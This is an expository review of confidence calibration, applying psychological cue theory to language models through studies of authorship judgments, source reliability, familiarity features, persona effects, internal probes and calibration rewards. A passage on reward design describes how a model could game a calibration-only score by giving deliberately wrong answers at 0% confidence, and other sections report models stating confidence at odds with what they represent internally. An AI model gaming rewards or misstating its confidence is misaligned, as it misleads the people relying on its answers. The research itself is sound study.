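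### Too confident or not confident enough?

Cue theory predicts error when a cue's validity changes, but it doesn't predict whether the error will be overconfidence or underconfidence. A student who learned a cue where it was right 60% of the time and uses it where it is right 91% of the time will be underconfident by 31 points. Gigerenzer and colleagues, who proposed the theory, say that people whose learned validities are off could err in either direction.

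The validity of real cues can rise or fall from one set of cases to another. In *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, Hoffrage and Hertwig calculated the validity of twelve cues to the size of German cities, both among the 65 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and among the 16 with more than 300,000. Seven of the cues were less valid among the 16 cities, and five were more valid. The table gives six of the twelve, with the gap for someone who learned a cue on the 65 cities and used it on the 16.

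| Cue | Validity, 65 cities | Validity, 16 cities | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short number-plate code | 92% | 65% | +27 |
| Team in the top football league | 90% | 65% | +25 |
| Airport | 89% | 78% | +11 |
| Larger area | 82% | 89% | −7 |
| Postcode | 80% | 85% | −5 |
| National pension office | 76% | 87% | −11 |

There is some reason to expect overconfidence more often than underconfidence, though the reason is arithmetic, not psychological. A cue learned at 91% can be at most nine points better in a new environment, but it can be far worse. The judge also tries the most valid cue first, and if a new environment reshuffles the validities, that cue will usually lose some of its advantage, just as the top scorer in one exam usually does a little worse in the next. This is only a tendency, since the strongest of the twelve cues, a city's symbol on the road map, was right 99% of the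 time in the larger class and 100% in the smaller one.

### Four ways to be miscalibrated

Several different things can go wrong when a judge meets new questions, and the theory expects a different confidence in some of them.

| What goes wrong | Confidence the theory expects | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Someone selected the questions | The learned validity | Overconfidence if they are misleading, underconfidence if they are easy |
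| The cue's validity has changed | The old validity | Either direction |
| The judge uses the wrong reference class | The validity in that class | Either direction |
| No cue is usable | 50%, if there are two options | None on average |

Selecting questions mainly creates a problem for whoever interprets the score, and a random sample from the same class can solve it. If the cue validities have changed, random sampling won't help, and the judge needs new feedback.

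Using the wrong reference class is a different problem, because the correct cue validities may already be known and the judge may be using others. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. A few of the signs they relied on were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse who had just come from an adult ward might be quite sure about a baby and wrong, even though the signs of infection had not changed in either babies or adults.

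Cue theory predicts that a judge with no usable cue will guess and say 50%, and so should not be overconfident. But *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes two experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people were overconfident. In one, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, with a mean confidence of 68%. In the other, people read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time, with a mean confidence of 65%.

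Noise at the bottom of the scale explains part of this. A defender of the theory could also say that these people had cues, such as a drawing style that seemed European, but misjudged their validity. That is plausible, but it means that the "50%" case may be rare, because people can nearly always find something that looks like a cue.

A little experience may even cause more overconfidence than no experience. In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), participants learned tasks such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. They were not overconfident at first, but became so after a few cases, when they had eagerly formed mistaken theories about the task. Chance alone can produce such theories. Someone who checks ten independent, worthless yes-or-no cues against four cases has a 48% chance of finding at least one that fits all four.

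The 50% rule also depends on the form of the question. If a person chooses "yes" or "no" by flipping a coin and reports 50% confidence in the answer, they will be right half the time, however the events turn out. But if they must state the probability of the event itself, saying 50% every time is calibrated only if half of the events happen. For most lists of dramatic possibilities, 50% would be far too high, and cue theory does not specify what number to give instead.

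### What kind of experience helps?

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting where a person learns with the target setting, where they use what they learned. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if the mismatch is systematic.

Their main example is a manager who predicts applicants' job performance from a test. If the firm hires only people who score above 10, the manager never finds out how the low scorers would have performed. If the strongest graduates stop applying, the manager's experience includes a kind of applicant who no longer applies. If the firm gives new employees excellent mentors, they perform well partly because of the mentoring, and the test looks better than it is. In the worst case, the manager judges applicants by physical appearance,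 which is unrelated to performance, so the two settings have nothing in common.

Wicked feedback can make someone extremely confident. Hogarth took one case from the physician Lewis Thomas, about a doctor in early twentieth-century New York known for spotting typhoid before symptoms appeared. The doctor felt patients' tongues before each prediction, and the predictions kept coming true because the doctor's hands were spreading the disease. In the formula, $v$ was close to 1, but $e$ would have been much lower for patients the doctor had only looked at.

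Experience is kind when the setting where it was learned matches the setting where it is used, so the same experience can be kind for one question and wicked for another. Hogarth and colleagues classify predictions beyond the range of past data as wicked. They also argue that people assume by default that the two settings match, partly because it is unclear, even in principle, how to correct for cases one has never seen. This would explain why confidence stays at the learned level when the environment changes.

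A changing environment can still be kind if the pattern of change is learnable, as with the seasons. Someone who has followed several generations of AI models might likewise learn how fast they tend to improve, even though no earlier model is a good match for the next one. This knowledge helps only as long as the trend continues.

Kahneman and Klein reached a similar view, though Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had studied how experienced fire commanders make good decisions quickly. They agree that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them, including prolonged practice and fast, clear feedback. Fire commanders and neonatal nurses usually have both, but long-term political forecasters have neither. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's research, in which highly educated experts were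 no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Skilled people can also face situations in their usual job where these conditions don't hold. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural heat shielding has unexpected damage.

These are conditions for accuracy, and calibration is easier in one respect. Someone who realises that no cue has any validity and says 50% on two-option questions is calibrated. Kahneman and Klein doubt that people often realise this. They think confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, whatever its quality, so flimsy, repetitive evidence makes people too sure.

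The idea that consistency sets confidence conflicts with cue theory. If it is right, a new question on which all the familiar signs happen to agree should produce high confidence, whether or not anyone has learned how valid those signs are. This account predicts overconfidence wherever weak evidence happens to fit together well, whereas the gap formula doesn't predict a direction.

### Learning how one does on unfamiliar questions

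The best argument that confidence can transfer is that unfamiliar questions are a reference class too. Someone who regularly answers questions outside their own field can learn how often they are right. The wine expert did this when he learned to expect odd bottles from his friend. Psychologists would call this second-order confidence because it concerns the reliability of one's own judgments, not the subject of the question.

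Suppose the student with the football cue has found that rules of thumb carried over to a new country are right about 65% of the time. In the country where the cue is right 60% of the time, the student now reports 65% confidence instead of 91%, and overconfidence falls from 31 points to 5. The gap formula still applies, but the cue is now "I am on unfamiliar ground", and its validity is the student's past success rate on unfamiliar ground.

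For this to work, the student has to notice that the case is unfamiliar. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise an anomalous case as a mark of real expertise, as when a physician sees that a patient's symptoms fit no known category and begins a deliberate search for the diagnosis. They also report that weather forecasters and engineers typically resist requests for judgments outside their competence. But they think people are much worse at telling their own sound intuitions from unsound ones. Some changes also leave no visible sign. A city whose club has a rich owner looks like any other city with a team, so a student who didn't know about the owners would have no reason to lower their confidence.

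People must also apply what they know about their own record, and there is evidence that they often don't. In interviews after the second city experiment, students explained their confidence by naming cues, such as a city's location in the industrial Ruhr region, where most cities are large. Gigerenzer and colleagues found no sign that the students had also used their expectations about their overall score. In the study by Arkes and colleagues, early feedback on tough questions reduced overconfidence, which suggests that people can apply what they know about their record when prompted.

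A success rate learned on one set of unfamiliar questions can also be wrong for another. Gigerenzer and colleagues say that people's estimates of how many questions they answered correctly fail for the same reasons as their confidence in single answers, as their students' estimates did on the representative city questions. The problem is worse for questions that nobody can yet score, because feedback comes only from unfamiliar questions that were eventually answered, and these may differ systematically from the ones that remain open. Hogarth's manager similarly gets no feedback on rejected applicants.

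Even if second-order confidence is well calibrated, a judge who says 65% on every unfamiliar question has no discrimination among them. To discriminate, the judge needs cues that separate easier unfamiliar questions from harder ones, and those cues must also keep their validity.

### Cues that work everywhere

Some cues may be stable because of how they are connected to the answer. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) give the example of predicting lung cancer from hospital records. Smoking raises the risk of cancer in every hospital, and cancer looks much the same on X-rays everywhere. Technicians' marks on the X-rays may also correlate with cancer, but that correlation can differ between hospitals. Wald and colleagues call such features spurious.

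Calibration offers a way to detect them. Suppose a program gives a group of patients in each of two hospitals a 90% chance of being ill, and 85% of them are ill in one and 95% in the other. If the groups are equally large, the program is calibrated on the combined data, but the features behind its 90% evidently mean different things in the two places. A program $f$ is calibrated across environments if, for every environment $e$ and every probability $\alpha$ that it gives there,

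$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid f(X)=\alpha,\ E=e\,]=\alpha$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise. Wald and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a program that meets this condition in enough training environments gives no weight to spurious features and will be calibrated in every new environment of the same type. Their main theorem assumes that:

- the outcome is equally common in every environment;
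- the features have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions among the ill and among the healthy, and only those of the spurious features vary between environments;
- the program adds up the features with fixed weights and converts the sum into a probability;
- there are no hidden variables, and the environment has no direct effect on the outcome;
- there are more than twice as many training environments as spurious features, and they differ from one another enough to satisfy a technical condition that nearly all sets of environments meet.

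Intuitively, each environment adds a constraint on the weights, and with enough varied environments, the weights can satisfy every constraint only if the spurious ones are zero. With ten spurious features, that takes at least 21 environments. A second theorem gives a similar result for predicting a quantity when some features cause the outcome and their distribution varies between environments.

The proofs also assume exact calibration and unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues present them more as motivation than as a full justification for using the method in practice. In one of their experiments, training an image classifier to be calibrated across several hospitals raised its accuracy from 67% to 76% at detecting tumours in tissue from an unseen hospital. That result is encouraging about spurious features, but it measures accuracy, while the theorem is about calibration. If illness is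 equally common everywhere, a program that gives every patient the same average risk would also pass the calibration test.

For unprecedented questions, the most worrying assumption is that the environment has no direct effect on the outcome. Wald and colleagues point out that without this assumption, the relation between features and outcome could be arbitrarily different in an unseen environment. The theorem gives good reason to prefer a judge calibrated in many varied environments over one calibrated in a single environment, but it can't establish that the next environment belongs to the same family.

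### Which world should the questions come from?

If calibration depends on the environment, a test of calibration has to sample from the right environment. Hoffrage and Hertwig conclude that a random sample must also come from the class in which people learned their cues, and an experimenter usually doesn't know what that class is. Classes also sit inside larger ones and contain smaller ones, so a representative sample of the 83 largest German cities is a biased sample of the 500 largest and of the ten largest.

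Hoffrage and Hertwig admit that they have no general answer, but they suggest some practical ones. An experimenter can choose a class that is small and complete, such as all African states, or build an artificial world and control everything participants experience in it. Experimenters can also count how often people come across things in ordinary life, for instance in newspapers. Brunswik went further in a 1940s study, in which an experimenter accompanied a graduate student around Berkeley, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, so that the questions came from her daily life.

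All of these methods except the artificial world need relevant cases that already exist. They would work for questions about ordinary programming tasks, which an experimenter can collect from people's actual work. If a kind of event has never happened, the experimenter has no cases to count and no moment at which to stop anyone. The experimenter can still build an artificial world in which such events happen, but wouldn't know whether its cues have the same validity as those in the real world.

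## Do language models base confidence on learned cues?

Psychologists developed cue theory to explain people's confidence, but it could also apply to language models. Pretraining fits a model to the frequencies in its training text, so the model may well learn how often a given cue goes with a given answer.

Models learn cues from examples, and they make the errors the theory predicts when a cue changes its meaning. There is much less evidence that the percentage a model states reflects how reliable it has learned the cue to be. Stated confidence often changes too little with relevant features, such as how precise an answer must be, and it also shifts with irrelevant ones, such as the role a user has assigned to the model.

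### Encoding a cue and reading it out

Psychologists have to infer which cues a person used from the person's judgments, but researchers can record a language model's internal states directly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) therefore splits Brunswik's lens in two. In the first lens, the model encodes the cues of a text in its internal states. In the second, it uses those states to produce an answer. The model may judge poorly because it missed a cue, or because it encoded the cue but gave it the wrong weight.

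Laubrock asked language models whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, and each set mixed human originals with AI versions. Laubrock tested six base models and their post-trained versions, all small, downloadable models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The study compared the probabilities that each model gave to "AI" and "human" as the next word, so the results measure a model's leaning between the two answers, not verbalized confidence such as a percentage.

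Laubrock measures discrimination with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"), which is a transformation of AUROC:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;z(\text{AUROC})$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion to the point on a standard normal curve below which that proportion of the area lies. Chance performance gives a d′ of 0, an AUROC of 0.76 gives 1, and an AUROC of 0.92 gives 2. A negative d′ means the model rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts.

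The texts contained good cues, and the models encoded them. Probes on the internal states reached a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. But the models made little use of this information in their own answers, many of which were close to chance and some well below it.

Post-training made the answers worse on average. Across the six models, d′ fell by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries, and Qwen3 8B's fell from −0.36 to −1.01 on the newspaper segments. The average decline was similar (0.29) when Laubrock included two other versions of the prompt, but results for individual combinations of model and set of texts varied a lot, and only eight of the 18 combinations declined under all three prompts.

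A bias towards answering "human" can't explain a negative d′, because it would shift the answers for all texts alike. Some features typical of human writing must have pushed the models towards answering "AI". Laubrock used the lens equation to identify these features in the chats. In four of the post-trained models, the matching of weights ($G$) was between −0.49 and −0.61, so these models tended to weight cues in the opposite direction to their validity. They treated long words, nouns, adjectives and low readability as signs of AI, but the AI messages in this set used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary.

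The idea that AI writes formally has some basis. By Laubrock's measure, the AI-written textbook summaries were more formal than the human ones, but the AI-written chats were less formal. The models may have been using a cue from the wrong reference class, like a nurse who applies the signs of infection in adults to babies.

To find out where post-training made the difference, Laubrock ran the base and post-trained versions of two models on the same prompts and swapped internal states between them. Swapping the states at the words after the text, where the question appears, transferred the difference from one version to the other. From the middle of the network onwards, swapping the states at the words of the text itself changed almost nothing. Post-training therefore seems to have changed mainly the second lens, although in one of the two models the states of the text also contributed in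 the lower layers.

Post-training can also help a model's answers reflect the information it holds internally. Laubrock asked the same models whether negated statements were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, yet the answers of one of them, Apertus 1.5, were worse than chance (d′ = −0.88). After the first stage of post-training, its d′ rose to 4.54, the highest possible on the test. Laubrock searched the data used at this stage for two of the models and found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. Post-training may therefore help when it includes valid examples of the judgment being tested, although two sets of training data are weak evidence for that.

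The base and post-trained models also differed in how they used a stated base rate. Laubrock told them that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge's log-odds should rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 3.67 to 10.93. A judge with no other evidence should move from 20% to 80%. A rise of 0.18 centred on even odds is a move from 48% to 52%, and a rise of 10.93 is a move from under 1% to over 99%. Post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general, and rewording the sentence about the base rate nearly halved the effect in one of them, but neither group used the base rate as a calibrated judge would.

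### Teaching a model new cues

Laubrock then tested directly whether training examples determine which cues a model follows. He trained several copies of one base model, OLMo 2 7B, on the same 20,000 example conversations, and most copies also on about 2,000 short judgments of German news articles. The labels in these judgments were correct in one condition, while in another they followed a stereotype, with the more formal articles labeled AI-written regardless of who wrote them. The table gives the resulting d′ on the three original sets of texts.

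| Added judgments | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, stereotyped labels | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Authorship, random labels | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic of the article | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of newspaper segments and textbook summaries, although different AI models had written those texts. On the chats, the same training lowered the model's AUROC to about 0.34, which is below chance. Training on the stereotyped labels helped on the textbook summaries, the only set where AI texts were in fact more formal.

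Cue theory predicts the reversal on the chats if a cue is carried into an environment where it means the opposite. Laubrock checked this explanation text by text, using a probe trained to recognise AI news from the base model's internal states to score each chat message. These scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct news labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. So the models trained on correct labels learned cues from the news and applied them to the chats, and nothing in the training stopped them from doing this on an unfamiliar kind of text.

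This is the closest thing to a demonstration of cue learning in a language model, but it used a single small model, and the 20,000 ordinary conversations did not reproduce the decline that OLMo 2 showed after its official post-training. The cause of that decline therefore remains unknown.

Laubrock asked for stated confidence only in a pilot study, in which four commercial models judged the chat messages. None of the models labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI with any of the five prompts, even though two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written those messages. Their confidence ratings were more informative. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings separated AI from human messages with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. The ratings of GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest model, ranked the messages backwards, with an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.34.

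### Recognising a cue without using it

Language models can identify which cue is more valid without relying on it more, whereas cue theory assumes that people who know a cue's validity will rely on it accordingly. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagree, for instance about where an object is. In the main comparison, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report to believe. Then they swapped the two records and asked again.

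A model that always follows the better record would reverse its choice, an effect of 100 percentage points. The table shows results for seven of the models on the most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column shows how much the choice depended on the order of the reports in the text, which should not matter.

| Model | Identifies the better source | Effect of swapping records, in points | Size of the order effect, in points |
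|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |

All seven models could identify the more reliable source, but the effect on their choices ranged from nothing to complete reversal. Zhang and colleagues don't count either choice as correct, because the evidence in these scenarios remains unresolved. But a source that is right half the time between two possibilities provides no information. If both records are taken at face value, the report from the better source, which is right seven times in eight, has an 87.5% chance of being true, so a model that ignores the records ignores strong evidence.

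Models that ignored the records still responded to other evidence. GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether several reports came from independent observations or from a single one. Each model seems to respond to its own set of cues, which may not include every cue it can identify when asked.

How a cue is presented affects whether a model uses it. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts in plain prose at the end of the prompt raised the effect of swapping records from 1 point to 26. Setting the facts out in a structured record and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout, although that model identified the better source 87% of the time.

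The study measured choices, so a source's record might have changed a model's confidence without changing its answer. The records also appeared in the prompt, whereas cue theory is about cues whose reliability is learned from experience. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a model's judgment reflects the evidence just because the model describes that evidence correctly.

### Familiar names

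The familiarity of a name is one learned cue that affects whether a model answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this cue with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found one feature that responds to known names and another that responds to unknown ones. Both features work across basketball players, films, cities and songs.

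These features influence whether the model answers or declines. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smallest Gemma 2 model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's influence made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

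Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before post-training had taught it to decline. Post-training apparently connected an existing familiarity signal to a new response, which fits Laubrock's account of a changed readout. The unknown-name feature was also more active on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, so it responds to at least one kind of novelty.

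Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known names and known answers suppress that group. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

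The mechanism fails when a name is familiar to the model but it lacks the answer. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one he did not write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention.

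The Transformer Circuits Thread article says that this explains only part of the behaviour. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Both studies also examine whether a model answers, not the percentage it gives when asked how confident it is.

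Familiarity is usually a reasonable cue, since a model that recognises a name has often learned something about it. But a question can be unprecedented even when every name in it is familiar. For example, "Will a superintelligent AI escape human control by 2040?" uses only words and ideas that are common in training text. If current models rely on a similar signal, it would do little to lower their confidence in their answer. The case for transferable confidence in the previous section depended on the judge noticing when a question is unfamiliar, and recognising names is a poor way to do that.

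### Does noise explain the hard-easy effect?

Like people, models are more overconfident on harder questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well.

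Those sets differ in much besides difficulty, so the researchers built another, called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and the age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20. US government life tables then give the true probability. For a guess $k$, a margin $r$, a current age $a$ and a sex $s$, it is

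$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of living to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who has reached that age dies at it.

With a margin of one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. These averages combine results that differed greatly between ordinary chat models and reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

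| LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Slope of overconfidence on difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

In the last row, difficulty is one minus the best probability that any guess could achieve. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and a mean confidence of 80%. The reasoning models did far better, but several of the chat models were also older or smaller, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

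Michael and colleagues argue that the hard-easy effect results from noise, because confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does. As in the dispute about human judgment, random error could explain some of the effect, since the true probability on the hardest questions is close to the bottom of the scale. But LifeEval avoids the other artefact that Juslin and colleagues identified, because it measures difficulty using the life tables rather than the models' own scores.

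Noise is also a poor description of confidence that hardly changes. The margin appears in the question, so a model that is about equally confident with a margin of one year and a margin of 20 is failing to use an obvious cue rather than misreading a faint one, much as some of the Qwen models failed to use a source's record. A judge who ignores a relevant feature will be overconfident when that feature makes success unlikely and underconfident when it makes success likely. Cue theory can therefore explain a hard-easy effect without noise, but only once someone has identified which features the model ignores.

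A sharper test would give models two equally difficult sets of questions, one drawn at random from a defined class and the other selected for being misleading. Cue theory predicts more overconfidence on the selected set. If confidence merely adjusts too little to difficulty, overconfidence should be the same on both. LifeEval can't distinguish between these explanations because it varies difficulty without selecting surprising cases. The other sets can't either, and in one of them, half of the 2,000 answers the models assessed were deliberately false. It is therefore unclear how much of the nine-point average overconfidence comes from the models and how much from the choice of questions.

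### Whose answer is it?

The role a model plays can change its confidence without changing its accuracy. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2024 to answer science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models were more confident as experts and less confident as laymen, but answered about the same share correctly. Demographic roles also affected confidence. Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet were more underconfident when playing a woman than when playing a man, while GPT-4o's confidence hardly varied.

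Cue theory offers a natural explanation. In human writing, the word "expert" is a fairly good sign that what follows is right. It stops being a good sign when a user calls a model an expert, because that doesn't change what the model knows. However, nobody has shown that models base their confidence on how often "expert" accompanies correct statements, and they may instead be imitating how experts and laymen talk.

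A model's confidence also depends on whether an answer appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions, each with one of its four options as the answer. The answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the same answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 points with the P(True) method, 18 with percentages and 27 with verbal labels such as "very high". The effect varied greatly between models. With percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and under 2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

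This may not be a pure bias, even though the content of the answer is identical, because a model's own answers are normally more likely to be right than a random option. In an earlier experiment with the same test, these models chose the right option 58% to 83% of the time. In the ownership experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented every option in turn as the model's own, so only a quarter of the answers were correct. A model that had learned to trust its own answers would look overconfident here for the same reason that students do when they face trick questions. Training that rewards assured answers could produce the same pattern, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

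A simple remedy may be to present a model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, which improved calibration in all six models. The main problem is post-training itself, which this change doesn't remove. When the researchers measured confidence from token probabilities, post-training raised expected calibration error by an average of 13 points, and the chat format added about three more.

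Even producing an answer can raise a model's confidence. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 short factual questions, and it got about a third right. When it rated its confidence in each answer, the mean was 87%. When it answered a batch of questions and then estimated how many were right, the estimate was 78%. When it estimated its score without answering the questions, the estimate was 25%, slightly too low.

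The fall from 87% to 78% resembles the confidence-frequency effect in the Konstanz students, who were less overconfident about their totals than about single answers. But the effect isn't consistent across models. On expert-level physics questions, estimating a total instead of rating single answers reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 43 to 32 points, barely changed Llama 3's and raised Claude 3 Sonnet's from 56 to 65. Estimating without answering the questions lowered all three to between 17 and 21 points. Cue theory attributes the human effect to a change of reference class, but these results give little evidence that the models make that change reliably.

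### A better signal inside the model?

A model that states its confidence poorly may still have the information for a better estimate. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times. They trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the model's internal state just before it began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

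A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of internal states, and the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04. Moving the internal state along one direction therefore barely changes the other probe's prediction. So the model seems to represent how likely it is to be right largely separately from how confident it says it is.

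Miao and Ungar compared how a model's internal states differed between high and low confidence with how they differed between high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the two differences were partly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it also solved the problem in the same response, they were partly opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. This may be related to the improvement that Xu and colleagues found when models gave their estimates without answering.

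The researchers then used the first probe to correct the models' stated confidence. For each maths problem, the probe estimated the chance of success, and the researchers adjusted the model's internal state by the amount that would, on average, make it state that number. ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama 3.1, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5.

Miao and Ungar conclude that miscalibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". That fits Laubrock's two lenses, but it goes beyond what the experiment shows. The improvement comes from the probe, which was trained on problems with known answers, and the adjustment only makes the model repeat the probe's estimate. Laubrock points out that extracting information from a model's states with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. In the authorship study, a classifier that only counted words did at least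 as well as the probes, so success at that task doesn't demonstrate knowledge of who wrote a text.

Cue theory may explain why the probe succeeds. The probe was trained on many maths problems, with feedback, and learned which features of the model's state accompany correct answers, while the model had far less training in judging its own work. If so, the probe has also learned cue validities, and its estimates are reliable only where those validities still hold.

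## Does calibration hold on unfamiliar subjects with known answers?

The simplest test of whether confidence transfers is to train a model on one subject and test it on another with an answer key. For example, a model might learn to state its confidence on mathematics problems and then answer trivia questions. In recent experiments, such training improved calibration on unfamiliar subjects too, but calibration error was usually several times larger there than on the training subject. Probes that read a model's internal states transferred less well, and some ranked wrong answers above right ones when the questions changed.

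In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that when classifiers, programs that assign inputs such as images to categories, were well calibrated on data like their training data, this did not guarantee good calibration on data that differed from it. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The models could partly do this on new kinds of task, but their predictions there were poorly calibrated.

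### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and a program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets no more than a confident mistake. Damani, Puri and colleagues argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that this reward scheme encourages overconfident guessing.

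They therefore had the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer, and made the reward depend on it. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) rewards a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score for that answer. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses 0.01.

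Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. The model receives $1-(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $-q^2$ otherwise, so its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

Once the model has chosen its answer, $p^2$ is fixed, and the penalty $(q-p)^2$ is zero only if the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the chance that the answer is right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.40 and stating 50% scores 0.45. A model that states $p$ as its confidence scores $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

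Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier calibration-only methods allow this. Adding a correctness term doesn't fix every scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, an honest answer at 50% confidence averages −0.19 (a loss of 0.69 plus 0.5 for correctness), so a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence does better by scoring zero. Under the Brier score, an honest answer never averages less than zero.

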